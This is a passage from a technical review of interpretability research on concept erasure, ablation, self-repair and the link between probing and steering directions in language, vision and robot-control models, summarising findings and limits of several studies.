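A good edit should change the target concept thoroughly and leave other concepts unchanged. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both on a grammar task in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT has to assign a higher probability to "locks" than to "lock". The target concept is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the concept to preserve is that of the nearer noun, "keys".

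They trained separate "validation probes" on unedited activations, using data in which the two numbers were statistically independent. These probes then scored each edit:

- **Completeness** is how close the probe's output for the target concept is to the intended output. For an edit meant to turn singular into plural, it is the probability that the probe gives to plural. For an edit meant to remove number, the ideal output is 50 percent for each value, and the score is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the probability of plural.
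- **Selectivity** is how little the probe's output for the other concept changes, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but poor reliability.

Canby and colleagues compared six methods. INLP and RLACE are meant to remove the concept by projection. RLACE finds its subspace by training the projection against an adversarial probe. The other four are counterfactual methods, which are meant to replace one value of the concept with the other. AlterRep takes INLP's probes and pushes the activation to the opposite side of each probe's decision boundary. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack make small changes to the activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the other value.

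These are the scores at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
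| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods scored best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two removal methods came last at nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers. They conclude that removal may not be an effective way to find out what a model uses.

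That conclusion depends heavily on how completeness is defined. INLP's score of 0.331 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83 percent on average, whether or not that value was correct. Suppose an edit gives every sentence the same activation, and the probe assigns plural a probability of 90 percent for that activation. The activation then contains no information about number, but the edit scores only 0.2.

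Canby and colleagues argue that the probe should stay frozen because BERT is frozen too and cannot adapt to the edit. Their score measures whether a frozen probe treats the edited activation as neutral, whereas the refit test measures whether the information is gone. They acknowledge that the probes never saw such activations in training, and that it is unclear what a neutral activation should look like, since no English noun lacks grammatical number.

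Some of the information probably survived. The validation probes in the table were nonlinear, and INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness when the probes were linear.

BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time, and AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most settings. Removing information about grammatical number should not lower accuracy that far. A model without that information would have to guess, and since 69.8 percent of the test subjects were singular, always choosing the singular verb would lower accuracy by only 29 points. The larger drop shows that AlterRep reversed the concept, so the drop is not a fair standard for judging how well the other methods removed it.

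The comparison also omits LEACE and ablation of the mean difference. It is good evidence against relying on INLP or RLACE, but weaker evidence against linear removal in general.

### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five of them and a sixth model that takes no instruction. Linear probes trained to predict the robot's actions explained 97 to 98 percent of the variance in those actions. When the researchers projected out the probes' directions, the robot failed its tasks.

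A linear edit seems to have removed the behavior here, but the evidence is thin. The appendix on this test reports the failure in one sentence, without a success rate or a comparison with random projections. It says that the projection eliminates linear decodability "by construction", which is true for the original probes, but new probes might still decode the concept.

The missing control matters because a robot's performance is easy to disrupt. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the activations at two layers of one model with random vectors of the same length. Success fell from 95 to 30 percent on one set of tasks and from 92 to 0 percent on another. This changes the activations much more than projecting out a few directions does, but it shows that a robot can fail without losing any particular concept. The probed variable is also the model's output, so removing it should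 be expected to hurt performance.

The same study has a cleaner test of whether models use the instruction. A linear probe could identify the type of instruction from late layers with over 99 percent accuracy in every model that takes one. The researchers then gave the models an empty instruction, which removes the information at the input, so no other layer or token can supply it. For the model OpenVLA-OFT, they found:

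| Tasks | Success with the instruction | Success with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing various objects | 100% | 96% |
| Different goals in the same scene | 98% | 12% |

The scene is usually enough to determine what the model should do in the first set of tasks, but in the second set the model also needs the instruction. An experimenter who tried only the first set might conclude that the model ignores its instructions.

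### When an erasure changes nothing

Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT gave the clearest null result among these studies. Incomplete erasure probably does not explain it, because a new linear probe failed to decode the boundaries after the edit and no transformer layers remained to rebuild them. Erasing part of speech with the same method had a large effect, so the method could detect a concept that BERT used.

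But in that test, BERT's input included the target word. When the researchers masked it, erasing phrase ends reduced accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while random deletion reduced it to 57.3 percent. This small effect suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when the task is harder. Erasing phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6, so BERT may also have used much of this information before the last layer. The original null result therefore supports only the conclusion that BERT did not need the linear information about phrase boundaries at its last layer to predict words included in its input.

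Incomplete erasure is more plausible when the edit is small. Grant and colleagues also switched off single features from sparse autoencoders. This had no effect on task success in 28 to 92 percent of the concept-task combinations they tried, depending on the model. They attribute these null results to other features that carry the same concept. If they are right, the edits left the concept available, and the null results are weak evidence that the model doesn't depend on it.

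If a model's behavior does not change after a concept is erased, a researcher can narrow down the explanation by training new probes on the edited layer and the layers after it. If the probes find the concept again, the experiment has not tested what the model does without it. If they do not find it at any token, and a similar edit to a concept the model is known to use does change the output, the better explanation is that the model does not use the erased concept. For example, an engineer who erases harmfulness at layer 15 and finds that the chat model still refuses should check for the concept in layer 16 and beyond, at every token of the prompt, before concluding that refusal does not depend on it.

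## Ablating components and the compensation that follows

Deleting part of a network changes the input to every later part, and the later parts may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It could explain why a chat model still refuses after an edit, because refusal may rely on one mechanism in the intact model and on another once the first is gone. Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from ablating whole components, such as attention heads and layers, so it is only indirect evidence about ablating directions.

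### Direct and total effects

A language model gives each candidate for the next token a score called a logit. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so it contributes directly to each logit. That contribution is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets later components recompute their outputs.

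For example, an attention head adds 3 to the logit of "Sorry", the word that begins a refusal. A researcher ablates the head, and the logit falls by only 1. Later components must have restored the other 2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the compensation as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2.

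Two very different networks give this result:

| Network | Logit before (head + later component) | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| A later head takes over | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| A later neuron normally cancels part of the signal | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

If each network refuses whenever this logit exceeds 0.5, the first still refuses after the ablation and the second does not. So we can't tell from the amount of self-repair whether the behavior survives. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes both cases with toy equations and reports experimental signs of both in a real model.

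### The Hydra effect and later measurements

Kevin Wang and colleagues had already reported compensation in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "After Ann and Bob met, Bob gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ann". Heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more. They suspected dropout was responsible, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

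McGrath and colleagues found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They applied resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and tried 15 replacements for each prompt. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention in layer 20 on the leading answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

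Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. It grew with the size of the loss, and at layer 23 of 32 the direct effect of the ablated attention layer explained 92 percent of the variance in compensation. Almost all the compensation at that layer came from the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The MLP layers had been lowering the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. This resembles the canceling neuron in the table more than a second mechanism taking over.

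Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when a single head is ablated. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, resample-ablating one head at a time, and repeated the experiment on other models. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers. The amount of compensation varied so much from token to token that they gave no overall percentage. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

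### Where the compensation comes from

Backup heads are the most familiar explanation for this compensation, but they may not be dedicated to it. Rushing and Nanda report that backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model when it reads general text. The backups also began copying names when given the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally receive. This suggests that both sets of heads respond to the same cue, and that the earlier heads normally change the stream in a way that stops the later ones from responding. This account is plausible for this task, but Rushing and Nanda note informally that models do not seem to compensate for the ablation of some other common types of head.

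A second source is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. It divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers S to S' and enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S' is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. It falls by less than 0.5 even though no later head or neuron has compensated. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the ratio exceeded 1 for 91 percent of tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent when the researchers substituted the head's average output, and 100 percent when they substituted zeros.

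Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they call it up to 30 percent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they describe the figure as a rough indication. This kind of repair cannot return an answer to the top rank after another token has overtaken it, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, apart from the effect of any constant terms.

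A third source of compensation is neurons that normally erase part of a signal. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most in the last layer offset at least 10 percent of the loss of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. But they picked the top neuron separately for each token, which favors large values. Many other neurons changed by small amounts that partly canceled out, and the neurons involved differed between prompts.

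Opposition between layers is common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

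Scaling one layer's output up or down before the next layer received it made the next layer's opposition rise or fall almost in proportion. Removing the output entirely often made the next layer's output point in the same direction as what was missing, most strongly in early layers. An ablation may therefore reveal part of a relationship that already existed between the layers.

### Ablation as a dose

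Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is mostly the effect of fixed connections that also operate in the intact model. They say ablation appears to trigger self-repair only because researchers compare two points, before and after the ablation.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the right verdict. They could then set the core to any value v and express that value as a dose:

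λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. A dose of 1 leaves the core's activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, which is the same for both statements.

At each dose, they measured how much a later direction contributed to the right verdict. They did this by swapping its activation for the one it had on the partner statement and recording how much the preference fell. The contributions roughly followed a line:

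contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through that direction, and "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral. For one neuron in Mistral, both numbers are about −0.4. Its contribution is −0.8 in the intact model, −0.4 at the midpoint and 0 after a full swap. The neuron opposes the right verdict in proportion to the core's signal, so its contribution rises by 0.4 between the intact model and the midpoint. Someone who compared only those two points might mistake this rise for a reaction to damage.

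Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. The researchers had chosen directions that promote or suppress words related to truth, so this ratio may not hold for the rest of the network. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½, with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range.

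This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but it doesn't show that the response is linear. Interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted the response at held-out doses better than the fitted lines did. Beyond a full swap, the response leveled off and the lines no longer predicted it.

The models' weights provide some independent support. Directions whose input weights aligned better with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But alignment predicted the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so the relationship isn't specific to the slope.

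### Why zero and the mean are different doses

The formula also shows that standard ablations are not interchangeable. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4. For the true statement, Δ = 2 − 6 = −4.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6, its own value | 1 | No change |
| 4, the average over a balanced dataset | 0 | No true-false signal |
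| 2, the partner's value | −1 | The signal for "false" |
| 0 | −2 | A stronger signal for "false" than the false statement gives |

On the false statement, Δ is 4, so replacing the activation with zero is a dose of 2, which makes the signal for "false" stronger than normal. Zero is neutral only if it lies at the midpoint.

The average is neutral across a balanced dataset but may not be for a particular pair. If another pair has activations of 5 and 4.5, replacing either with 4 gives the first a dose of −3 because the gap between the two is small. In the experiments, doses from mean replacement reached a size of 5.1. Resample ablation is even less predictable, since a value from another true statement may change almost nothing, while one from a false statement may reverse the signal.

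Directional ablation sets a coordinate to zero, so the same arithmetic applies. In the earlier example, harmless requests gave h·w = 3 and harmful ones 5, so the midpoint is 4, and ablation gives a harmful request a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(3 − 5) = −4. This is a much stronger sign of harmlessness than any harmless request provides. If the two values are reversed, the dose is 4, an exaggerated sign of harm. Setting the coordinate to the midpoint instead removes the signal without exaggerating either side.

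### How much of the earlier evidence this explains

The strongest reinterpretation concerns the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, where Ahmad and colleagues repeated their test on heads other researchers had already labeled. They varied the output of two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten heads in the next two layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup name movers.

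The largest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head known for suppressing whatever name the model is about to predict. The slopes of the five backup heads add up to only −0.31. That sum is approximate because the effects can overlap, but it suggests that much of the compensation in this case comes from a head that stops suppressing the answer.

The slope still doesn't show whether a spare mechanism exists. In the opening example, the head that takes over has own = 2 and γ = −2, so it contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 when the signal is neutral. The canceling neuron has own = 0 and γ = −2, so it contributes −2 and 0 in the same two conditions. Both are counterweights and produce the same self-repair, but only the head keeps the logit up. Ahmad and colleagues' table includes a real example like the head, a Mistral neuron with own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093. According to its fitted line, it contributes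 almost nothing until the core's signal weakens.

This helps reconcile Ahmad and colleagues' dose account with *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which proves that measuring components one at a time in an intact network can fail to distinguish dormant backups from irrelevant parts. The paper instead ranks components by how much more their ablation matters once the main components are gone, which recovers the known backups in GPT-2. A fixed slope can produce such a dormant backup, but a component that has no slope in the intact model and switches on only after damage would contradict the dose account. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out such components elsewhere.

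The older results from larger models fit the account less completely. The late MLP layers in *The Hydra Effect* behave like counterweights, and McGrath and colleagues described the compensation as approximately linear. Nobody has varied the dose for the attention layers that grew in importance, so they could still involve a switch. The random doses of resample ablation might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, but this is untested on ordinary text, which has no true-false partner for each token.

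LayerNorm rescaling also remains a separate mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the changes they checked to it, but they swapped signals instead of deleting them and say the result does not carry over to deletion. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed rather than on how much the ablation changed the activations.

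### From components to directions

Ablating a head removes everything that head writes, but other heads can still write the same information. Directional ablation removes the activation's coordinate along one direction, regardless of which components wrote it. If a researcher does this at only one layer, later layers can write along that direction again.

Results from Patrawala and colleagues suggest that compensation could happen within a single layer. They approximated a layer's response to small changes in its input with a linear map. Along some directions that the previous layer had written strongly, the response was close to −1, so the layer subtracts about one unit when the input rises by one unit. By the same approximation, it adds about one unit back when an edit removes one, and ablating such a direction once would have almost no effect after that layer. Along other directions the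 response was about 0.5, so the layer would make the removal about 50% larger. The researchers did not test the directions of concepts such as harmfulness, and a full ablation may be too large a change for the approximation to hold.

Projecting out the direction w after every component writes to the stream prevents this kind of rebuilding. A backup head that writes along w then has no effect, but one that writes along a perpendicular direction u does. If the refusal logit is h·w + h·u, and a backup head adds 2 along u when the original signal of 3 along w disappears, the logit falls only from 3 to 2. The projection also shortens the vector that enters the final LayerNorm. If w held 4 percent of the squared length, LayerNorm scales up the rest by about 2 percent, which again leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged.

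No one appears to have published a direct test of whether models compensate after a direction is removed. McGrath and colleagues listed a Hydra effect for features as an open question. Ahmad and colleagues only conjecture that if refusal partly recovers after an ablation, the cause could be counterweights that the ablation released.

The closest evidence for compensation has other possible explanations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected a direction for derailed answers out of all 80 layers of a language model to prevent later layers from restoring it. Most of the derailing stopped, but 9 cases remained in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other. The directions fitted in the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so ablating one leaves about a third of the other's squared length (1 − 0.82²). The remaining cases could therefore reflect an imprecise direction rather than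 compensation.

Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT made part of speech readable again. This is evidence that information returns, but it does not establish that any component changed its output to offset the loss. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that a direction added to the residual stream fades over later layers, but this may not apply to removal. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives that further training, by contrast, pushes earlier layers to write the missing information into directions the projection leaves free.

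A direct test would set the harmfulness coordinate to several values between its harmful and harmless levels, first at one layer and then at all of them. At each value, the researcher would record every later component's direct effect on the refusal logit. If these effects changed gradually, starting with the smallest shift in the coordinate, the compensation would come from connections already active in the intact model. A sudden rise near the midpoint would point to a backup that switches on. The researcher would also have to count refusals, because a large compensation may only reflect the loss of an opposing signal.

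## Comparing directions that detect with directions that control

Several recent studies measure detection and control separately in the same model to determine whether one direction does both. Most test control by steering, which gives only indirect evidence about removal, because a behavior can depend on a direction even if adding that direction does not trigger it.

### Output format and invented entities

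*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) studied two behaviors in Gemma 2-2B-it, a chat model with about two billion parameters. When asked for data in JSON, this model always wraps its answer in code fences, the marks that set off code from ordinary text. The researchers subtracted the output weights for a fence from those for an opening brace to get a direction that favors plain JSON. Projecting activations onto this direction showed whether the model was about to write a fence. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

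One vector therefore both detected and controlled the format. But an independent method, which fitted a direction to the difference between fenced and unfenced activations, produced a direction nearly perpendicular to that vector.

The other behavior was making up facts about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones, yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented entities. The researchers built a refusal direction from the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot", minus those of words such as "Yes" and "The". They compared it with two directions that detected invented entities. Its cosine was 0.12 with the one built from the output weights of cautious and confident opening words, and −0.06 with the other, the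 mean difference. Unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

Adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often. Adding the word-based detecting direction reduced made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 percent, so it had some control over the behavior. The researchers then rotated this direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible ones. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The researchers compared these results only with the unedited model. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 85 percent refusals and the rotated one 90 percent, a difference of one question, so the rotation may not have helped.

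The researchers tested removal only briefly. Switching off the 500 neurons at layer 15 that best separated invented from real entities did not change the model's behavior. After they projected out the detecting direction, the model still predicted "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", with about the same probability. That prediction is a poor test because the model also copies the names of real entities. Llama-3.2-1B would be a better subject because, in a small test, it refused every question about an invented entity and answered questions about real ones. Projecting out the detecting direction in Llama would test whether this selective refusal depends on that direction. The researchers instead steered Llama away from refusal, and it made up answers to 80 percent of the questions about invented entities.

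### Why the angle predicts little

Galeone and colleagues rejected the low cosine of 0.12 as the explanation for why detection did not give control. Format is easy to steer, yet the cosine between its mean-difference detector and its word-based control direction was also near chance. The two behaviors differed in whether the control direction could also detect. The format direction detected fences almost perfectly, but the refusal direction had an AUROC of only about 0.7 for invented entities.

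A direction can fully control a behavior even when its cosine with the probe is low, as a variant of the earlier example with harmfulness c and formality n shows. Let h = (c + 8n, n). The probe (1, −8) recovers c exactly, the mean difference is (1, 0), and the cosine between them is 1/√65, or 0.12. Suppose the model refuses when the probe's output exceeds one half. Adding the mean difference to a harmless request raises that output from 0 to 1, so the model refuses. Ablating the mean difference leaves (0, n), so refusal no longer depends on harmfulness and the behavior is linearly removable.

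The reported cosine may also result from overlap between the word lists that define the two directions. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and nearly identical before and after Gemma's instruction tuning, which the researchers suggest may reflect a regularity of language models. But both directions give "I" a positive weight and "The" a negative one, while "It" has a positive weight in the detecting direction and a negative one in the refusal direction. If all the words' output vectors had the same length and were perpendicular to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.05/√(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.11. This is only a rough estimate because real word vectors are not perpendicular. The comparison needs repeating with lists that share no words.

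*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) provides broader evidence that the best directions for probing and steering differ. It compared a family of directions for three concepts in three models. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was in all six main combinations, and in 59 of 60 combinations in a test across layers. This fits the theory of linear erasure, in which the LEACE edit measures a concept with the probe's direction and subtracts along the mean difference. The experiments added and rotated directions but did not remove any.

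### Wrong answers that steering did not correct

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct factual errors in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Their probes predicted whether a model would answer a trivia question incorrectly, with a best AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73 depending on the model. They then added the mean difference in activations between right and wrong answers at one layer, just before the model began its answer. They tried six strengths in each model, and none corrected any answers.

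The researchers offer two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or an edit at one layer and one position may be too crude. Correcting wrong answers is also a problematic goal, because the right answer is different for every question and adding the same vector each time cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. A fairer test would be whether the edit can make the model answer "I don't know" when it lacks the fact. An exact zero is surprising, since even a disruptive edit should correct a few wrong answers by luck. Knowing how many answers changed at all would help to interpret that result.

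Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning, which Liu calls overthinking. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing "other". Liu tried 29 versions of steering on up to 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy, although steering changed between 38 and 56 percent of the answers in the three versions that Liu examined more closely.

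The timing of the signal could explain much of this failure. The 71.6 percent comes from activations at the end of the response. A probe at the end of the prompt scored 54.4 percent, where chance is 50. Steering during the response therefore has to prevent an error that probes can detect mainly after it has happened.

Liu also tested removal by projecting out the mean difference for overthinking at layer 16. This corrected 131 answers but made 177 others wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Ten random directions produced an average gain of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The abstract calls the mean-difference edit LEACE, but according to a footnote it was ordinary mean-difference projection, and the full LEACE edit remains untested. A variant that partly adjusted for correlations between coordinates lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

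Liu favors the explanation that the overthinking signal shares directions with information the model needs to answer, as can happen in superposition, but accepts that the direction might instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning. In either case, the experiment shows that removing the direction harmed the model's performance. It is weak evidence about linear removability, because nobody has shown that the model's errors depend on the overthinking signal.

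### Removing the features that a truth probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested removal on a behavior more clearly linked to the concept. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether factual statements were true and instructed it to answer falsely. A truth probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

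They then subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model always gave a valid answer, so the edits had not destroyed its ability to answer.

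The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent. The size of the edit does not explain the difference. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9 percent of the activation's length, while the 16 shared features made up 5.7 percent but flipped about twice as many answers. Features chosen only by the model's sensitivity flipped 5.4 percent, so neither ranking alone was a good way to choose features.

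Projecting out the probe's whole direction still flipped 18.1 percent of the answers, so the probe had found something that affects them. The study's title therefore describes individual features better than it describes the probe direction.

Flipping answers is also different from ending their dependence on truth. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. If half of the statements were true, the model's answers would be unrelated to truth at 50 percent accuracy, so the edit moved the model further from that point:

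| If half the statements were true | "True" answers to true statements | "True" answers to false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 79% | 98% | 19 points |
| After the edit | 62% | 96% | 34 points |

On this assumption, the edit pushed the model toward "False" and made its answers depend *more* on whether the statement was true. Counting answers separately for true and false statements would distinguish this outcome from successful removal, which a flip rate cannot do.

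### Information that is readable in one place and used in another

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that decodability and causal influence each occurred without the other in a vision transformer trained to count shapes. The model divides an image into patches, represents each as a token, and adds a CLS token that collects information for the final answer. The researchers swapped whole tokens between two versions of an image with different numbers of objects, then checked whether the model's count changed.

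In the middle layers, linear probes decoded the total count poorly from tokens that contained an object. But moving one of these tokens from an image with two objects to an image with one changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from these tokens with over 90 percent accuracy, but swapping them had no effect on the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90 percent in the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

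The object tokens in the middle layers probably carried part of the count. In one test with three objects, swapping a token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. An edit can therefore do harm even at a location where a probe performs poorly. Edits in the final layers may have had no effect because the CLS token had already collected the relevant information from the other tokens. If so, projecting the count out of the object tokens at that stage would change nothing, however well a probe could read it.

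*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that the relationship between detection and control can also vary between models. Across the layers of the speech model Whisper, probe accuracy for a speaker's sex or gender had almost no correlation with the benefit of steering (0.004). For age in another speech model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64.

The studies of detection and control differ in what they edited and in how much they tested:

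| Study | Edit | Largest model tested | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galeone and colleagues | Addition, plus brief removal checks | 9 billion parameters, but mostly 2 billion | 20 to 55 questions in most conditions |
| Roy and colleagues | Addition | 7 billion | 500 questions |
| Liu | Addition and removal | 8 billion | 1,273 questions |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Removal | 9 billion | 1,600 statements |
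| Huang and Chang | Swapping whole tokens | One 12-layer vision transformer | 20 pairs of images |

All five papers are preprints. The removal results from Liu and Tiwari and colleagues are the most relevant to linear removability, but each comes from one model and one layer. There are more failures of steering, but they cannot show that projection would fail.

### Edits that work through a dormant route

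*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, ICLR 2024) showed that a successful edit can also be misleading, because it can change a model's behavior through a route that the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is −2 times the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries x to the output. The first also carries x but has no effect on the output. They call the second unit dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

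The direction v = (1, −1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third unit. If the input is 1 and a researcher replaces the activation's coordinate along v with its value for an input of 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, −2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5. The edit produces this output by using information from the first unit to switch on the second, although it appears to show that v carries the number to the output.

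Directional ablation can mislead in the same way. Projecting out v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0 for every input, because the dormant unit now cancels the signal from the third unit. This edit works if the goal is only to stop the network from copying, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally relies on v.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the name-copying task from the studies of self-repair. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They trained a search method to find a direction that encodes the order of the names, then swapped the coordinate along that direction between sentences with opposite orders. They repeated the swap after removing the part of the direction that does not affect later computations.

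| What they swapped at layer 8 | Fall in the preference for the right name | Choices between the names reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

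A fall of more than 100 percent means that the model on average preferred the wrong name. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so the MLP probably did not normally carry the name order. The effect of the learned MLP direction depended mainly on a part of it that later computations do not use, as in the three-unit network. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its unused part. In GPT-2 XL, swapping along a learned MLP direction could also change which fact the model recalled, but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the unused part.

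They recommend editing the residual stream because all later computation has to pass through it, whereas information can bypass a single MLP. This is reassuring for directional ablation, which researchers usually apply to the residual stream, but it is not a guarantee, since nothing bypasses the hidden units in the three-unit network either.

### The published reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these effects reflect how networks spread information over many units. They see nothing suspicious about a useful direction that includes a component later layers ignore, because normal activations also vary along such directions.

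Their main technical objection is that the test also flags a direction that everyone accepts. They changed the second weight in the three-unit network from −2 to 2 and applied the test to the third unit itself. Swapping that unit between inputs of 1 and 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. When they removed the ignored part of the unit's direction, the same swap raised the output only to 1.8, losing 80 percent of its effect.

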